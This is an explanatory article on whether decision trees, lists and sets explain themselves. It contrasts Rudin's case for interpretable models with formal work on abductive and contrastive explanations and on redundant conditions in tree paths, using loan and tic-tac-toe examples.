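# Whether decision trees, decision lists and decision sets explain themselves, and why interpretability is hard to define

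## Trees, lists and sets of rules, and the claim that they explain themselves

Decision trees, decision lists and decision sets are three related ways of writing down a rule that sorts cases into classes. In machine learning, a program derives the rule from past cases with known outcomes, and people then use it to predict, for example, whether a new borrower will repay, a patient has a disease or a released prisoner will reoffend. A person can read a small model of this kind on a single page, but can't do the same with a neural network or a vote among hundreds of trees. Researchers therefore commonly call the three forms interpretable, and many hold that such a model needs no separate explanation because it already is one. Critics reply that nobody has rigorously defined "interpretable", and that the reason a person reads from the model often includes conditions that the prediction did not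 depend on.

### One loan decision in three forms

A classifier is a function that takes a value for each *feature* (an input variable, such as age or blood pressure) and returns one of a finite number of classes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, write it as κ: F → K, where K is the set of classes and F, the feature space, contains every possible combination of feature values. The function has a value at every point of F, including combinations that never occur in the data. A sentence such as "everyone with a guarantor gets the loan" is therefore a claim about all possible applicants.

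Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no features: whether an applicant has a past default (x1), a steady income (x2) and a guarantor who will pay if the applicant cannot (x3). The feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points. The lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has a steady income and no past default, and refuses everyone else. One applicant has no past default, no steady income and a guarantor, which is the point (0, 0, 1).

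A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time, starting at the root, and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The lender's policy fits this tree:

- Past default?
  - No: steady income?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: guarantor?
      - Yes: **approve**
      - No: **refuse**
  - Yes: guarantor?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**

The applicant follows the "no" branch at the root, "no" at income and "yes" at guarantor, and reaches "approve". The natural explanation is that path: the applicant has no past default, no steady income and a guarantor.

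A *decision list* is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule whose condition holds gives the prediction:

1. IF guarantor THEN **approve**
2. ELSE IF past default THEN **refuse**
3. ELSE IF steady income THEN **approve**
4. ELSE **refuse**

Here the same applicant stops at rule 1, and nothing below it matters.

A *decision set* drops the order. Each rule stands alone, and a default prediction covers the inputs to which no rule applies:

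- IF guarantor THEN **approve**
- IF no past default AND steady income THEN **approve**
- Otherwise **refuse**

Only the first of these rules applies to the applicant. If both had applied, they would not have conflicted, because both lead to approval. Rules conflict when they apply to the same input but make different predictions, which is called negative overlap. In *Decision Rules*, a chapter of an online textbook, the statistician Christoph Molnar describes the usual remedies, such as a vote among the rules. He adds that interpretability may suffer when several rules apply at once.

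The three forms convert into one another. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that every decision list is a one-sided decision tree, and that writing each path from root to leaf as a rule turns any tree into a list. The leaves of a tree also form a decision set. The conversion is mechanical, but it can produce more rules than necessary. The loan tree has five leaves and so yields five rules, while the set above needs only two and a default.

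### Where the claim comes from

People have regarded decision trees as readable for about as long as they have grown them by computer. Rudin and colleagues date the first tree algorithm to 1963, and Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace rule-based learning to the 1960s. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva dispute this view in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, but they trace it to the origins of the field, along with the habit of treating the features on the path to a prediction as its explanation.

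The best-known statement of this claim comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, a co-author of CART, the 1984 method that became a standard way to grow trees. Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability, citing his study in the late 1970s of why criminal cases in Colorado took so long to come to trial and sentence. He grew a large tree, put it on an overhead projector and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One branch split off District N, where delays were longer, but Breiman did not comment on it. On his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys in District N "were dragging their feet." The judges could evidently see what the tree did and connect it with what they knew. Nobody tested whether they could correctly say why the tree predicted a long delay for a particular case.

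Breiman gave single decision trees only a B for prediction. He compared them with random forests, which grow many trees with some randomness in each and let them vote. On a dataset for recognising letters of the alphabet, the single tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of the test cases and the forest 3.4 per cent. The error rates were 5.9 and 2.9 per cent on breast cancer data, and 25.3 and 24.2 per cent on diabetes data. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a vote among a hundred trees. Breiman concluded that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, and he advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

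That advice marks a division that the field still uses. One can restrict the model in advance to forms that people can follow, or train whatever predicts best and then apply a second method to explain it. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls the first approach interpretability by design, and its models "intrinsically or inherently interpretable". He calls the second post-hoc interpretability. People claim *intrinsic interpretability* for trees, lists and sets, meaning that a person can understand the model from its own form, with no added explanation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) make a strong version of this claim in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They write that post-hoc methods only approximate, while an intrinsically interpretable model guarantees an explanation that exactly represents its internal logic. Molnar is more cautious. He calls only the simplest models, such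 as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", "if at all", and he regards the border between the two approaches as blurred.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The most influential argument for using such models where lives and liberty are at stake comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against keeping a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret, and adding a second model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first perfectly, because it would then be the same function in readable form and the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanatory model is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of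 those cases. Even when the predictions match, the two models may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this conclusion holds for the approximation but may be false of COMPAS.

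An interpretable model avoids all this because the explanation and the computation are one and the same. The obvious retort is Breiman's: such models predict worse. Rudin calls the necessity of that trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and offers this decision list, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. IF age is 18–20 and sex is male THEN predict arrest within two years
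2. ELSE IF age is 21–23 and there are 2–3 prior offences THEN predict arrest
3. ELSE IF there are more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest
4. ELSE predict no arrest

On the Broward County data, the short list's rates of true and false positives and negatives are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A questionnaire that long is also likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of surveys with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who reads the short list can also see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can weigh that separately.

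Rudin adds a reason to expect such models elsewhere, which she takes from Breiman. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. When he removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and saw it as a problem because each model gives a different picture of which variables matter. Rudin argues that when the set of accurate models is large, it probably contains some that a person can read. This is a reason to search for one, but it doesn't prove that the search will succeed. Her proposed ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions allows for this, since it applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well.

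Breiman's figures for single trees came from CART, which picks each split greedily and never revises it. Rudin and colleagues compared CART with GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, on a small classic dataset called Monk 2. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.44 per cent accuracy on the test cases, while GOSDT produced one with 9 leaves and 73.15 per cent. This is only one dataset, but it shows that a tree's weakness may lie in the training method rather than the form. Rudin's own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid also suggests that the form may not be the problem. Different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came when the team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the data and corrected them. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation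 to build. Billa and colleagues ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity, meaning few conditions or terms, took significantly longer to train. They compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results do not show how these methods compare with black boxes.

The argument from faithfulness is also limited because it applies to approximations of a whole model, but not to exact statements about one prediction, such as "with a guarantor, this applicant would be approved whatever the other answers". That statement is completely faithful to the loan model without being a copy of it. Someone can therefore accept all of Rudin's objections to approximations and still want computed explanations, even for a tree.

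Rudin does not define interpretability by model type. In the later survey, Rudin and colleagues describe an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints, fixed by the domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Formally, one chooses from a family of models the f that minimises

average loss of f on the data + C × interpretability penalty of f,

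subject to whatever hard constraints the domain imposes. For a tree the penalty may be the number of leaves, and C then sets how much accuracy one would give up for one leaf fewer: at C = 0.01, with loss measured as the share of errors, an extra leaf must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. For tabular data the constraints usually include sparsity, which Rudin supports with the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven items at once. For photographs sparsity makes no sense, since a model that looked at five pixels would enlighten nobody. Even for tables the survey warns that sparser does not always mean more interpretable, because people distrust accounts that seem too simple. Its authors doubt that a single best definition exists and see no great loss in that, since nobody expects a single best measure of accuracy either. The position is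 sensible for an engineer with a particular hospital or court in view. It also means that "decision trees are interpretable" is not, by itself, a claim that anyone could check.

### Three things the claim can mean

*Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects the many competing definitions of interpretability in an appendix, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton has doubted that the word refers to a single concept. For trees, lists and sets, it helps to separate three abilities that a reader might have.

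**Seeing how the model computes.** The reader can inspect every step between input and output. Rudin and colleagues mean this when they write that SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature's contribution to a prediction, is unnecessary for a sparse tree because the tree already shows which variables it uses and how. The reader can inspect the steps of a tree with ten thousand leaves just as well, although nobody could understand the tree as a whole.

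**Predicting what the model will do** means working out its answer for a new case, or for a change to an old one. If the loan applicant's guarantor withdraws, a reader can follow the tree to "refuse" in seconds. The model's size and layout matter a great deal here. A person can also have this ability without the previous one. For example, a loan officer who has watched a secret scoring system for years may be able to guess its decisions.

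**Saying why the model gave this output** means naming what it was about this case that led to the prediction. Molnar takes for granted that a reader can do this with a tree, by listing the conditions that led to the prediction. Rudin makes a similar point about a large decision set for refusing loans. One rule might refuse applicants with a short credit history and a bad past trade, and another those with a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent trades. Even if the model had hundreds of such rules, filled several pages and was hard to grasp as a whole, the bank would need to show a refused client only one rule that applied to her, because that rule alone guarantees the refusal.

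The loan example shows that a reader can also follow a model's steps without learning which conditions its decision needed. The tree and the list compute the same function, but the tree's path gives three conditions for approving the applicant, while the list gives only the guarantor, which is enough by itself. Both correctly describe the steps taken, but as an answer to "why?", the path includes two conditions that the approval did not need. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, bases his case against intrinsic interpretability on the ability to answer "why?". He accepts that people can produce explanations for trees, lists and sets by inspecting them, but he equates interpretability with explanations that are succinct and irreducible, meaning that nothing can be dropped from them. Rudin's strongest arguments concern the ability to see the computation. The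 two sides contradict each other less often than their titles suggest, and mainly when a defender of these models goes from "one can see everything the model does" to "one can therefore see why it did this".

### Literals, normal forms and hard problems

The dispute about reasons has a mathematical side, which needs a small vocabulary. A *literal* is a single condition on one feature, such as "age over 50" or x3 = 1. Literals joined by AND make a conjunction, and conjunctions joined by OR make a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF. The approvals in the loan example have the DNF

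(x3 = 1) OR (x1 = 0 AND x2 = 1).

A decision set whose rules all predict one class, with the other class as the default, is a DNF formula, and Rudin and colleagues use the two names interchangeably.

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. Checking every point in the feature space takes longer than that, because each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of points. Three features give 8 points, and fifty give about a quadrillion. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would also provide one for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. No known method solves any NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Finding the best possible decision tree for a dataset is NP-hard, which is why CART and similar methods make greedy choices instead.

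The standard hard problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT, which is to decide whether any assignment of values to a formula's yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. A *SAT solver* is a program that either finds such an assignment or proves that none exists, and it can test a proposed reason. To check whether a guarantor is enough for approval, we give the solver the formula "x3 = 1 AND the model refuses". No assignment satisfies it, so the reason holds for every possible applicant. Replacing x3 = 1 with x2 = 1 tests whether a steady income is enough. It is not, since the solver can return x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, which describes an applicant with a steady income whom the model refuses because of a past default and no guarantor.

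NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problems that arise in practice are often easier. Marques-Silva, who worked on SAT solvers in the 1990s, complains in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that machine learning researchers routinely mistake theoretical hardness for practical impossibility, although solvers have improved remarkably over two decades. Rudin makes the same point about training. Finding the best rule list is hard in general, yet CORELS found a provably optimal one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

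## What a complete explanation with nothing superfluous is

Under the lender's policy, having a guarantor is enough for approval. Having both a guarantor and a clean record is also enough, because adding a condition to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. If sufficiency were the only test, the applicant's whole file would be a perfect explanation. A good answer to "why?" should therefore also contain no condition that could be dropped with the rest still being enough for the decision.

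Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use these two requirements to define a narrower substitute for interpretability. In *No silver bullet* they doubt that researchers will ever agree on a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. They instead call a model *comprehensible* if a person can inspect it, without the help of a program, and find a set of features that is both sufficient for the prediction and irreducible. The advantage of this definition is that a program can check whether the person's answer is right. However, the definition doesn't specify the person's level of skill or a time limit, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev rely on their own judgement of what an average decision maker could work out.

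### Sufficient sets, AXps and CXps

Number the features from 1 to m, and take a case v = (v₁, …, vₘ) with the prediction κ(v) = c. A set S of features is a *sufficient set* for this prediction if

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A set S of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their given values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. An *abductive explanation*, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It answers the question "why this prediction?" Logicians call the corresponding conjunction of literals a prime implicant.

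A *contrastive explanation*, or CXp, answers the question "why not another prediction?" Changing the features in S can alter the prediction if

for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ c.

S is a CXp if this holds for S but not for any smaller set inside it. An AXp must hold for every input that shares certain values with the case, while a CXp requires only one input as an example.

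The loan policy has three binary features and approves when x3 = 1, or when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same function with the first feature reversed. The lender refuses an applicant with no past default, no steady income and no guarantor, the point (0, 0, 0). The set {2, 3} is sufficient for this refusal, because the lender refuses anyone who has neither a steady income nor a guarantor. Neither feature can be dropped, because the lender would approve this applicant if they had either one. So {2, 3} is an AXp, and it is the only one. For the same reason, the CXps are {2} and {3}, so the applicant's clean record appears in no AXp or CXp.

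An applicant with no past default, a steady income and a guarantor, the point (0, 1, 1), is approved. This approval has two AXps. One is {3}, because a guarantor is enough, and the other is {1, 2}, because no past default and a steady income are together also enough. Changing the approval to a refusal requires removing the guarantor and changing either the default record or the income, so the CXps are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

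The formal explanations are the same whether the lender writes the policy as a tree, a list or a set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that the definition of a formal explanation reflects the function that the model computes. Comprehensibility does depend on the written form. For the applicant whose only asset is a guarantor, the first rule of the loan list names exactly the AXp {3}, while the path through the loan tree does not.

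The word "abductive" can mislead, because abduction in science and everyday life is inference to the best explanation, which may be wrong. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as noticing something surprising, thinking of hypotheses, judging how plausible they are and picking the best. The "hypotheses" in an AXp state the values that features actually have, so they are all true and involve no guessing. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, answer recent doubts about the name by showing that an AXp is a minimal set of such statements which, together with a logical description of the model, entails the prediction.

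### How AXps and CXps determine each other

Three possible applicants would get a different answer from the well-qualified one. For each of them, note the features on which the two differ:

| Refused applicant | Features that differ from (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | {2, 3} |
| (1, 1, 0) | {1, 3} |
| (1, 0, 0) | {1, 2, 3} |

Fixing a set of features guarantees approval exactly when the set shares at least one feature with every set in the right-hand column. If it shared none with one of those sets, the refused applicant in that row would match the well-qualified applicant on every fixed feature, and the guarantee would fail. The sets in the column that contain no other set in the column are the CXps {2, 3} and {1, 3}.

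A *hitting set* of a collection is a set that shares at least one element with each member of the collection. The AXps are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the CXps. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are {3} and {1, 2}, which are the two AXps. The CXps are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers, building on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can use the duality to derive all those of the other.

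It also follows that a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states in a proposition. Marques-Silva calls such a feature relevant, and calls it necessary if it occurs in every AXp. By the duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction. In an example from *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), the only AXp consists of education, status, occupation and relationship, so changing any one of the four can change the prediction. For the well-qualified loan applicant, all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

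### Shrinking a sufficient set

The usual way to find an AXp is to start with all the features, which are always sufficient together, and try removing them one at a time. If the remaining features still guarantee the prediction, the feature stays out. Otherwise it goes back in. One pass is enough because a feature that is needed in one set is also needed in any subset of it, since the subset fixes fewer values. A model with m features therefore needs m checks, each of which tests whether some input has the same fixed values but a different prediction.

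For the well-qualified applicant, the result depends on where one starts:

| Order | Feature tried | What would remain | Approval still guaranteed? | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2, 3} | yes | {2, 3} |
| | 2 | {3} | yes | {3} |
| | 3 | none | no | **{3}** |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | {1, 2} | yes | {1, 2} |
| | 1 | {2} | no, (1, 1, 0) is refused | {1, 2} |
| | 2 | {1} | no, (0, 0, 0) is refused | **{1, 2}** |

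Both results are irreducible, but {3} has one feature and the other has two. Only {3} is also a smallest AXp, meaning that no other AXp has fewer features. A prediction has several AXps, sometimes very many, whenever the case satisfies the policy in several independent ways. If a lender approved anyone who met at least five of ten conditions, an applicant who met all ten would have 252 AXps, one for each choice of five.

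Finding the smallest AXp is generally much harder than finding an irreducible one. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that finding an irreducible set takes a number of solver calls proportional to the number of features, while finding the smallest is a problem of a kind that theorists believe to be harder than NP. It is easier for some models, such as linear ones, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. In a linear model, each free feature can lower the score by at most a known amount, so one can fix the features with the largest amounts first. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, extended this method to linear models that may abstain when the score is near the threshold. Their formulation for explaining an abstention with as few features as possible is NP-hard, but on ten public datasets their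 method ran faster than an earlier one that guaranteed only irreducibility.

Even the smallest AXp may have more features than a person can take in, as *No silver bullet* concedes. Some researchers shorten explanations by accepting a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Inputs that never occur

A sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every matching point in feature space, including points that are impossible in reality. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of pregnant men, whom the space contains if the features include sex and pregnancy. An explanation may therefore contain conditions that rule out people who cannot exist.

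An AXp that guarantees the prediction for every conceivable input also guarantees it for every real one, so it remains correct but may be longer than necessary. Suppose the lender accepts guarantors only for people with a steady income. The refused applicant's lack of income then guarantees the refusal by itself, because it rules out a guarantor, and the AXp {2, 3} has one feature too many. The problem is more serious for CXps, which may depend on inputs that cannot occur. The CXp {3} implies that a guarantor would have changed the decision, but its witness is a person with a guarantor and no income, whom the lender's own rules exclude.

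The standard reply is to write down the constraints and consider only inputs x that satisfy them. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary AXp then contains an AXp computed under the constraints, so explanations can become shorter. This requires knowing the constraints, although Marques-Silva points to a method that infers them.

Constraints can also create superfluous explanations. Suppose a lender's model approves exactly those applicants who have a guarantor, under the constraint that everyone with a guarantor has a steady income. When the model refuses an applicant with neither, "no guarantor" is an AXp. The constraint makes "no steady income" an AXp too, although the model ignores income. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations logically correct but superfluous, and show that their number can grow exponentially. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same possible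 cases and more. "No guarantor" covers everyone without a steady income, as well as people who have a steady income but no guarantor, so it is kept and "no steady income" is discarded. Finding an explanation that meets this standard is computationally much harder than finding an ordinary AXp.

A less demanding approach is to check the guarantee only on a sample, such as the training data, as Létoffé and colleagues do for complex models. This removes impossible applicants, if the records are accurate, but it also removes possible applicants who happen not to be in the data, so the guarantee no longer covers the next person who applies. The objection is therefore only partly answered, because whether a condition is superfluous depends on which inputs one regards as possible. An explanation should include that information.

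### One explanation among many

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves applicants who meet at least one of three conditions: they are over 20 and want the loan for education, they have a credit score above 700, or they have more than 50,000 in the bank. One applicant is 30, wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and has 60,000 in the bank. Her approval has three AXps: age with purpose, credit score, and bank balance. If she sees only the first, she cannot tell whether her credit score played any part or would have been enough by itself. The full list is short here, but in other cases it may be too long to understand.

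This complaint is old in research on abduction. *A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) gives an example in which all the explanations are minimal, so minimality gives no basis for choosing between them. One reply is to choose according to the reader's preferences. A simple way to do this with the deletion procedure is to try dropping the features the reader cares about least first. This makes the choice deliberate, but it also lets a lender decide which of several true reasons to give an applicant.

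Biradar and colleagues instead combine all the AXps into a score for each feature. The Holler-Packel index counts the AXps that contain the feature. The Deegan-Packel index also counts them, but weights each by 1/k, where k is the number of features in the AXp. The responsibility index is 1/k for the smallest AXp that contains the feature. Létoffé and colleagues use a Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If features are added to a set in random order, a feature's score is the probability that adding it first makes the set sufficient. The scores for this applicant are as follows.

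| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |

The Holler-Packel index does not separate age from credit score, the distinction the applicant lacked. The other three indices do, but by different amounts. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so anyone choosing a score must first choose the axioms. No column shows that age and purpose count only together, which is immediately clear from the three AXps. Scores are therefore a poor substitute for a list of three AXps, though they are a useful summary of hundreds.

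The number of AXps matters less for the definition of a comprehensible model, because a reader has to find only one. That AXp is a correct reason for the prediction, but the reader may still not know the other reasons.

### What suffices and how the model computed it

An AXp states what was enough for a prediction but not how the model reached it. *No silver bullet* treats this as a virtue, arguing that the model's internal details are generally of no interest to a human decision maker. That is plausible for an applicant who wants to know what secured the loan, but less so for a developer or an auditor. Suppose a regulator forbids lenders to consult past defaults for applicants who have a guarantor. The loan tree breaks this rule because it tests for a past default at the root, but the loan list obeys it because it approves people with guarantors before checking anything else. The two models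 have the same AXps, so an auditor can tell them apart only by reading the models themselves.

Rudin's case for models that people can inspect still holds under this definition of a good answer to "why?" Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that there are valid reasons to deploy such models in high-risk settings. They reject only the reason that people can find correct and irreducible explanations by inspecting the model.

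### Whether superfluous conditions can still inform

A shorter explanation is more informative about the model, even if the extra detail in a longer one seems harmless and appears to give a fuller picture. "Anyone with a guarantor gets the loan" covers four of the eight possible applicants, while "Anyone with no past default, no steady income and a guarantor gets the loan" covers one. The short rule implies the long one, but the reverse does not hold, and a reader of the long rule may wrongly infer that the clean record helped. Izza and colleagues add that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation may keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms that are crucial to the diagnosis. Their experiments measure trees, however, and only tests on readers can show how much the extra conditions distract them.

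An AXp can leave out useful detail. It fixes each feature at its exact value, so the applicant with a credit score of 750 learns only that a score of 750 is enough. Under the lender's rule, any score above 700 is enough, which is more useful for her to know if her score is about to fall. Marques-Silva describes inflated explanations, which replace each exact value with a set of values for which the guarantee still holds. In his example, "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0" becomes "x1 = 0 and x3 is 0 or 2". The inflated explanation names the same features but covers more cases, and computing it is in the same complexity class as computing a plain AXp.

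## Reading an explanation off a decision tree

The path through a decision tree always gives a sufficient reason for the prediction, but that reason is often longer than it needs to be. It is sufficient because every input to a well-formed tree follows exactly one path, so any other input that meets the same conditions ends at the same leaf. Learners do not always produce well-formed trees. Izza and colleagues point to published trees with paths that no input can follow, because two conditions on the path contradict each other, and to a well-known tree in which some inputs reach no leaf.

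A textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post shows where superfluous conditions come from:

- Long post: **skips**
- Short post: new thread or follow-up?
  - New thread: **reads**
  - Follow-up: known author?
    - Yes: **reads**
    - No: **skips**

For a short follow-up by a known author, the tree predicts "reads". The *path explanation*, which lists the conditions met on the way to the leaf, is that the post is short, is a follow-up and has a known author. But the tree also predicts "reads" for short posts that start a new thread, so a short post by a known author gets the same prediction in either case. The tree tests the thread because the author matters only for follow-ups. In general, a condition is superfluous if every input that meets the remaining conditions gets the same prediction. The *redundancy* of a path explanation is the share of its conditions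 that one can drop while the rest still guarantee the prediction. Here it is one third.

### The tic-tac-toe tree

A tree for tic-tac-toe is a recurring example in this literature. The OSDT algorithm, a forerunner of GOSDT, learned it from finished games. Each feature records whether X holds a particular square: the centre (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) or top right (x5). Class 1 is a win for X.

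- x1 = 1: **1**
- x1 = 0: test x2
  - x2 = 1: test x4
    - x4 = 1: **1**
    - x4 = 0: test x5
      - x5 = 1: **1**
      - x5 = 0: **0**
  - x2 = 0: test x3
    - x3 = 0: **0**
    - x3 = 1: test x4
      - x4 = 1: **1**
      - x4 = 0: test x5
        - x5 = 1: **1**
        - x5 = 0: **0**

The input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) describes a board on which X holds the bottom right and top right squares but none of the other three. Its path tests all five features and ends in class 1. Features 3 and 5 are enough by themselves, however. To check this, fix x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 and try all eight combinations of the other three features:

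| x1 | x2 | x4 | Path taken | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | x1 = 1 (four combinations) | 1 |

Both features are needed. Changing x3 alone gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), changing x5 alone gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the tree puts both in class 0. So {3, 5} is the only AXp, and the other three of the path's five conditions are superfluous.

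Marques-Silva gives an AXp for each of the eight paths. The last column below follows from them, although his own table has 60 per cent where the third row should have 50, and 40 per cent where the fourth should have 25.

| Path | Class | AXp | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 1 | {1} | 0% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | {2, 4} | 33% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 | {2, 5} | 50% |
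| x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 25% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 0% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | {3, 4} | 50% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 1 | 1 | {3, 5} | 60% |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, x5 = 0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 40% |

Six of the eight paths contain superfluous conditions. The condition x1 = 0 appears on all four of the longer paths to a predicted win, and it is superfluous on each because the tree immediately predicts a win if X holds the centre. Someone who reads such a path as a list of reasons could easily conclude that X won partly because X did not hold the centre. OSDT penalises size, so these conditions do not result from a needlessly large tree.

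### How much longer than necessary a path can be

There is no limit to the number of superfluous conditions on a path. Consider the function that is 1 if at least one of m yes-or-no features is 1:

f(x1, …, xm) = x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm.

A tree that computes f exactly can answer 0 only after it has tested all m features, because any untested feature might be 1. If it tests them in the order x1, x2, …, xm, the input in which only xm is 1 has a path with m conditions, because the tree doesn't reach the 1 until the last test. Yet xm = 1 alone guarantees the prediction, so the AXp is {m}. With a hundred features, 99 of the 100 conditions are superfluous. If the tree uses another order, the same thing happens to the input whose only 1 is in the feature tested last. A better learning algorithm therefore cannot avoid the problem if it outputs an exact tree that tests one feature at a time.

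The shortest reason for a prediction can involve more than one feature. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the function (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) OR … as an example. A standard learner produced a tree for it with paths that test every feature, but two features are enough for the prediction, however many the function has.

These are worst cases. In the tree for f, half of all possible inputs have a 1 in the first feature, so their path has only one condition, and that condition is necessary. If all inputs are equally likely, the average path has fewer than two conditions. The path with m conditions that ends in class 1 fits only one input in 2^m, or one in 1,024 when m is ten. The proof rules out a general guarantee that paths are close to irreducible, but finding out how far they usually are from irreducible requires measurements on real trees.

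### Trees without redundant paths

Izza and colleagues also work out when a tree has no redundant path. Each path must be a prime implicant of its class, meaning that removing any of its conditions would lose the guarantee of that class. If we write the paths to each class as a formula in disjunctive normal form, we cannot drop a conjunction or a literal without changing the function. The conjunctions also cannot overlap, because no input follows two paths. So the function must divide the entire feature space into non-overlapping pieces, each of which is an irreducible reason for its class. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions allow this and that such trees should be very rare in practice.

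With two classes and yes-or-no features, part of this restriction is visible in the tree's shape. Suppose a test leads on one side directly to a leaf of class c and on the other side to further tests. At least one leaf below those further tests must also predict c, since otherwise the tests would all lead to the same answer and serve no purpose. On the path to that deeper leaf, the original test is superfluous, because its opposite result also leads to c. In a tree without redundant paths, each test must therefore lead either to two leaves or to two further tests.

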